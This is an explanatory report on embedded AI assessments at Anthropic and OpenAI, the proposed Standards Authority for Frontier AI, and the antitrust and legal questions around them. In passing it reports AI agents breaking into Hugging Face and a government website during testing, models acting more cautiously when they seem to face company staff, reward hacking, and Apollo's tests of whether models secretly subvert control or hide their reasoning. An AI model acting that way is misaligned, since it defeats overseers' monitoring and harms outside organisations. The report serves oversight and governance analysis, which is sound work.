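On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that evaluators work inside the companies so that outsiders could tell whether a company had slowed down. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Under these terms, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

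OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do likewise and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Outside evaluators had until then mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this is not enough because some of the main risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its own models, often long before the public can try them. An outside tester can ask a model thousands of questions without learning that the company has given the model passwords to the company's servers.

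GovAI recommends that embedded assessors cover at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The assessments should be continuous, and the assessors should publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, was sceptical. He told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. He also worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

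Chiodo's two points conflict, since assessors who talk more to employees are more likely to befriend them. INPO reduces this risk by moving its teams from plant to plant. An AI assessor could rotate its staff, though that would be hard in a field with few qualified people.

The model may also treat an evaluator differently from an ordinary user. In August researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to be an AI company's employee. An assessor working inside the company could easily look like an employee to the model. Older models' written reasoning sometimes identified the person asking, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so the change in behaviour is harder to spot.

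### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic was the first of the two to name a partner. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended.

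Anthropic says embedded evaluators should have broad access. They should be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak directly to employees. They should also be able to check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Checking commitments and reporting incidents go well beyond testing models, and make the evaluator more like a panel that judges a company's conduct.

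The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, about four times INPO's annual budget around 2011. But the money is meant to build capacity and is not a budget for inspecting Anthropic.

Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it gains when they trust the models. It is probably less likely than a small nonprofit to depend on one AI company's fees, but it has more to lose from a report that frightens its clients. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. It also says many details are still being worked out. Until it publishes them, Amodei's promises about publication and redaction are the main evidence of what Accenture will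 be free to say.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company linked the work to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its controls.

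The terms differ a good deal. The main press accounts of the launch did not report whether Apollo, METR or Goodfire receives a fee.

| Assessor | What it examines | Whom it may speak to | What it may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff whom OpenAI selects; others only after involving OpenAI | Two reports, after redactions | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
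| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No interviews in the access OpenAI listed | Findings, after redactions | Fee not reported |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | A report on released models only, after redactions | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not specified; it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Fee not reported |

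Apollo has the most ambitious task. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms at length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
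- If a model did plan something of the kind, its reasoning would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a clean record in tests and daily use proves much less if a model can hide its reasoning.

If all six work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI. An INPO team of 20 spends about 40 person-weeks on site at a nuclear plant. So Apollo's visit is not short by the standards of other industries, though INPO returns every two years and has a settled idea of what to look for.

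Unusually, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it informally unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could use the monitor's logs to establish this. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that Chiodo thinks matters most.

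OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR will study a single reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries things, is rewarded for success, and can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR may sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of what it did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the monitors themselves, would come closest to what the accord asks of an outside auditor, but it depended on the two sides agreeing its scope.

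An assessor that examines only one training run can miss most serious problems. Suppose a company has ten runs, each equally likely to contain one serious problem, and the assessor catches 80% of the problems in the run it examines. It would then catch only 8% of the problems across all ten runs. METR should do better than that because OpenAI's largest run is probably riskier than the average run, but finding no problems there would provide little evidence about the other runs.

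METR already knew how little an outsider can read in a short time. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had investigated one of the summer's incidents, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Transluce has published the clearest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. During a six-week pilot that starts in early December, Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier tests.

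OpenAI approves each Transluce employee in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because a company knows that the report will disclose any important refusal. It works like "if not, why not" reporting, except that an outsider keeps the record.

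If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models, so the public will have to trust the committee on those models. Yet GovAI's main argument for embedding assessors is that risks can arise inside a company before it releases a model.

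Goodfire's role is the least like an assessment. It will use its own software to look inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems. This could make the models safer than another critical report would. But thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and an organisation that helps debug a model is poorly placed to judge it afterwards. He also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

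### What the critics wanted

Most critics accepted that the four organisations were well chosen but objected that the access was not what Altman had promised. Transluce itself states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale listed three shortcomings: the assessors' scopes were very narrow, only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. An employee who is not on Apollo's approved list can approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company may well keep quiet.

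Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the summer's incident. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised full access. Both may resent being fired, but they saw the negotiations from the inside. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals involved sharing information improperly with an outside safety partner. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

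OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and to share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

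The reply is partly right. Anthropic says the same about standards, and a company has good reasons to open its internal messages slowly, because they contain trade secrets, legal advice and employees' private information. After a summer of security failures, OpenAI could hardly let a few dozen outsiders read everything. OpenAI is also easier to criticise because it has disclosed more about its terms than Anthropic has.

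But some guidance existed. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and GovAI had published its recommendations eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement. More importantly, the critics were judging OpenAI by Altman's own words, not by an industry standard. The lack of a standard also does not explain why an assessor with "employee-like access" needs permission to talk to an employee.

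OpenAI invited the assessors voluntarily, as thezvi points out, and he is glad it did. The pilots' narrow start will matter less if they lead to broader assessments in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks early that year, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. They had not settled the details when they announced the pilot.

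### An assessor and a panel do different jobs

Even a well-run embedded assessment would not be an independent panel. Transluce's pilot and the national panel that reviewed Australian energy companies until 2022 illustrate the difference:

| | Transluce at OpenAI | Energy Charter's national panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How good are the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour? | How well are the companies keeping their promises to customers? |
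| Evidence | Models, their written reasoning, test transcripts, safety documents | Disclosures, public forums, submissions, interviews with chief executives |
| Companies covered | One | About twenty |
| Duration | Six weeks | Three yearly reviews |
| Who bears the cost | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing and equipment | The signatories |

The energy panel had to trust much of what companies told it, but Transluce can read a transcript and check whether OpenAI's test detected a model lying.

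The energy panel could ask about anything that affected customers, from managers' pay to shareholders' instructions, but Transluce's pilot is narrower. If OpenAI's tests were excellent but the company ignored the results under pressure to launch a product, the pilot would cover the tests but not the company's failure to act on them. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function.

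INPO examined the operators' failings at Peach Bottom and traced them to headquarters. An assessor contracted to examine one training run could find an equally serious fault but have no authority to ask who had allowed it.

A panel could use the assessors' reports as evidence, which would give it the technical knowledge that the energy panel lacked. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is best placed to do this, and the accord gives a similar role to a board committee at each company. Directors can order managers to act, which gives such a committee a great advantage over any outside panel. However, its members are also responsible for the company's success, and they see only one company. The accord does not require them to tell the public what they read or what they did about it.

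## The proposed standards authority for frontier AI and the laws behind it

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor and decides what its controls should achieve. A standards body for the whole industry could take over both decisions. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026 and wanted the American government to oversee it. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without the government.

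### What Hassabis proposed

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models because Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said no rules governed the talks on restoring access. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

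He wanted an expert body to test models before release under an agreed procedure. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Other models are exempt.
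2. Developers voluntarily share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

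If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. This would take expert staff and a lot of computing power, and Hassabis expects the industry to pay for most of it.

His essay says that the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but not how many. Axios reported that he has in mind a board with an independent majority, where winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) would sit alongside industry and government. An independent majority would stop companies from outvoting the experts, but it would protect the body less if companies could choose the experts or cut off its funding. The essay does not say who would appoint the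 board. The American chemical association chose the members of its advisory panel and decided when to close it.

The voluntary stage would mainly add a settled procedure and a permanent expert staff. Its thirty-day limit is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before release. The White House already had a voluntary review with the same limit, according to Scripps News, though it had not published which models were eligible or how the review worked.

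Testing just before release would also have come too late for the summer's worst incidents. Biometric Update points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached other organisations' systems during testing, before customers had the models. Hassabis wants the body to encourage strong internal cybersecurity, but he lists this among the best practices that developers would adopt voluntarily.

Within a day, the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk had called it "a good starting point for discussions". TechCentral identifies China as the plan's clearest gap, because Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A ban on deployment in the United States would hurt a company that sells access there but would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

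### From a federal body to an industry one

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later came a fuller account, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the planned work. SAFA would:

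- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

The work on auditors would fill a gap in the accord, which lets almost anyone audit. Defining the commitments could matter even more, because the 2023 promises were often too vague for outsiders to prove that a company had broken one.

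The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests them under voluntary agreements with developers, but some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do so thoroughly.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support in the administration. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw no such consensus and told CNN that Congress was less qualified than the developers to settle the details. Some of the companies' representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

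Scientific advisers reportedly under consideration include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject very well. But METR is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, so Barnes would advise a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, and SAFA would need a rule on when advisers must stand aside.

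The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026, but they had given themselves until early 2027. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. A shared measure would help outsiders see who had crossed a limit, but rivals would first have to agree to the proposal.

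On 4 December executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the Buckingham Palace launch of another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and the businesses deploying their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. The principles' best-known supporter is Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains Google DeepMind's chair.

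### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses their staff, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, so in its formal structure it is much like the planned authority.

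FINRA's power comes from federal law, which in practice makes most brokers join, so a broker it expels can no longer deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. This supervision discourages FINRA from going easy on its members and gives small firms somewhere to complain if larger rivals use the rules against them.

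| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, most brokers that deal with the public | Not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US | No |
| What can a breach cost? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Nothing specified at first; later, the American market | Not set out |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody in government |

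A developer that SAFA expelled could still release its next model immediately. But membership could become valuable, as it did for nuclear utilities once their insurer relied on INPO. If insurers or government buyers required a SAFA-approved audit, a developer would lose money by leaving, though the reported plan does not mention either group.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering a body that would have been more like FINRA because it would have reported to the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but has no particular expertise in judging whether a model can help someone make a virus, so it would have needed to hire that expertise or borrow it from CAISI.

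### Who should hold the power

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed on independent testing before release and on a body that could restrict dangerous models. They differed mainly on who should have the authority.

Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block an unsafe model. Companies would be subject to such an agency without having to consent, and they could not leave it. Anthropic's part in planning SAFA is consistent with this preference, since a company can want a law and still work on a substitute while Congress does nothing.

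Others fear a regulator under the president's control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead. The June shutdown gives this fear some basis. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that officials could now use export controls against any AI company that became "inconvenient". But a private standards body would leave those powers in place, so officials could still block a model that had passed every test.

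Other critics think voluntary standards are too weak. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has argued that international financial standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He thinks a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act.

ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, draws a similar conclusion from the companies' record. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but insists that government set them and make them mandatory, because developers have gone back on safety commitments. Under the group's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal regulator could never lower a standard once it had set it. This would prevent the kind of retreat that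 Anthropic made in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause. But an early standard may turn out to be badly designed. CAISI's tests and the developers' own methods change every few months, and a regulator that could not relax a useless requirement would waste effort on it.

Meta opposes a common authority of either kind. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call during the summer. The company thinks each developer should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That fits the accord it signed, under which every company hires its own auditor. But a company's mistakes can hurt more than itself and its customers, which weakens Meta's position. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested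 them.

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects to who would be in charge. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks whose interests the rules would protect. Cohere would gain if these competitors were weaker, but his concern is fair. A test that costs $20 million per model is a small expense for Google but might be prohibitive for Cohere. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would help until Cohere built a frontier model. An independent board, a right of appeal and fees that rise with a company's size would address more of the objection.

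### What competition law allows

Gomez's word "cartel" also raises a legal issue. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may decide alone to slow down for any reason, but an agreement among rivals to slow down creates legal risk, and the degree of risk depends on its terms.

| What rivals agree to do | Likely treatment under American antitrust law |
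|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new way past their safeguards | Low risk if they leave out prices, customers and business plans |
| Use a common safety test | Usually defensible if each company still makes its own decisions and the test does not shut out smaller rivals |
| Limit how fast they train models, or fix release dates | High risk, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |

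Federal agencies have already given guidance on warnings. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model but warns that it may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Most of SAFA's planned work would belong in the table's second row, and the slowdown that Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate belongs in the third.

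*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that good intentions may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to protect public safety, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers could reply that they would be limiting a specific hazard and would still compete on price and quality, but no court has yet accepted that argument for an AI slowdown.

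In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's remark may suggest that he was ready to coordinate without permission, or that OpenAI intended to act alone, which would be legal. The consumers have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of one.

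Amodei called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one. The different forms of protection would do different things:

- An exemption passed by Congress could protect the companies from both government and private lawsuits.
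- Under the Justice Department's business-review process, companies describe a plan and officials state whether they currently intend to challenge it. Private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers, could still sue.
- An existing law on joint research and standard-setting can reduce the damages that companies face, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.
- Government supervision can help too. Courts have declined to apply antitrust law to some conduct that the SEC closely supervises.

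When the plan for federal oversight stalled, SAFA therefore lost a possible legal defence as well as a source of authority.

Officials were unsympathetic to the request. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep smaller ones out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

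The sceptics are persuasive about shared tests and warnings, for which companies can already get guidance, but less so about limiting the pace of development. In the models of AI races described earlier, a common speed limit reduced danger far more than safety spending alone, yet antitrust law makes this kind of agreement the riskiest for companies. A government could avoid that problem by imposing the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law rather than forming a cartel.

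### Laws that bind developers

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and the code of practice offers these companies one way to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

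Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign at all. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has given up the easiest way to prove that it does and must persuade regulators by other means. By contrast, once AGL and Origin left the Energy Charter, they no longer had to show anyone that they were keeping its promises. The AI Act as adopted lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

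The United States has no federal equivalent. CAISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model, so its testing agreements work only as long as both sides want them to. Some states have gone further. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and a legal duty removes the choice that the accord leaves to each company. California has provided for a register of AI auditors, but a register by itself shows only who claims to be an auditor. Whether it keeps out incompetent auditors depends on the conditions for joining it and on whether the state removes those who do bad work. If SAFA sets its own qualifications, developers may also face two conflicting lists of auditors.

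Australia announced the broadest plan in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) outlines the plan, which would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The plan would cover much of what SAFA intends to do voluntarily. But the government has not published a bill, a starting date or a definition of which companies it would cover. Australia may also struggle to make developers change how they train models abroad, because it accounts for a small share of their revenue.

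### When a broken promise becomes a legal claim

A company may have to answer in court for a safety promise it made voluntarily. American federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The FTC's usual test is whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The statement does not have to be a contract. A signatory that advertises its membership in a charter and ignores the rules can therefore face some legal risk, even if the charter has no penalties of its own.

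The legal risk depends on how a commitment is worded. Suppose a developer tells customers in January 2027 that it has hired an outside auditor, as the accord's signatories agreed to do by the end of December. If it has not, the statement is false, and a regulator can prove it by asking for the contract. A statement that a company takes safety seriously gives the regulator almost nothing to test. Promises about the future fall between these two cases. A company may honestly change its mind, but it deceives customers if it never meant to keep the promise or keeps advertising it after dropping it. Anthropic announced that it was weakening its pledge to pause, which would make a deception claim harder to bring.

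California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more direct. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a leading developer, but a public finding that it lied about safety could cost it more in lost customers.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A broken safety promise could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but the claim of endangerment might succeed even if the company had never promised anything. The case is new and its allegations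 are unproven, so it is too early to know whether a court will hold an AI developer to a voluntary pledge. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers is even weaker evidence that pledges can be enforced, because an inquiry is neither an accusation nor a finding.

If such cases succeed, companies may respond by promising less. Lawyers were wary of the Canadian chemical industry's first statement, and an AI developer's lawyers could likewise advise replacing "we will" with "we aim to". The accord's signatories already use "aim to" when describing their board committees' first meetings. Lawmakers can prevent this by writing the duty into law, as Illinois has done with audits, so that a developer gains nothing by making its own promise vague.
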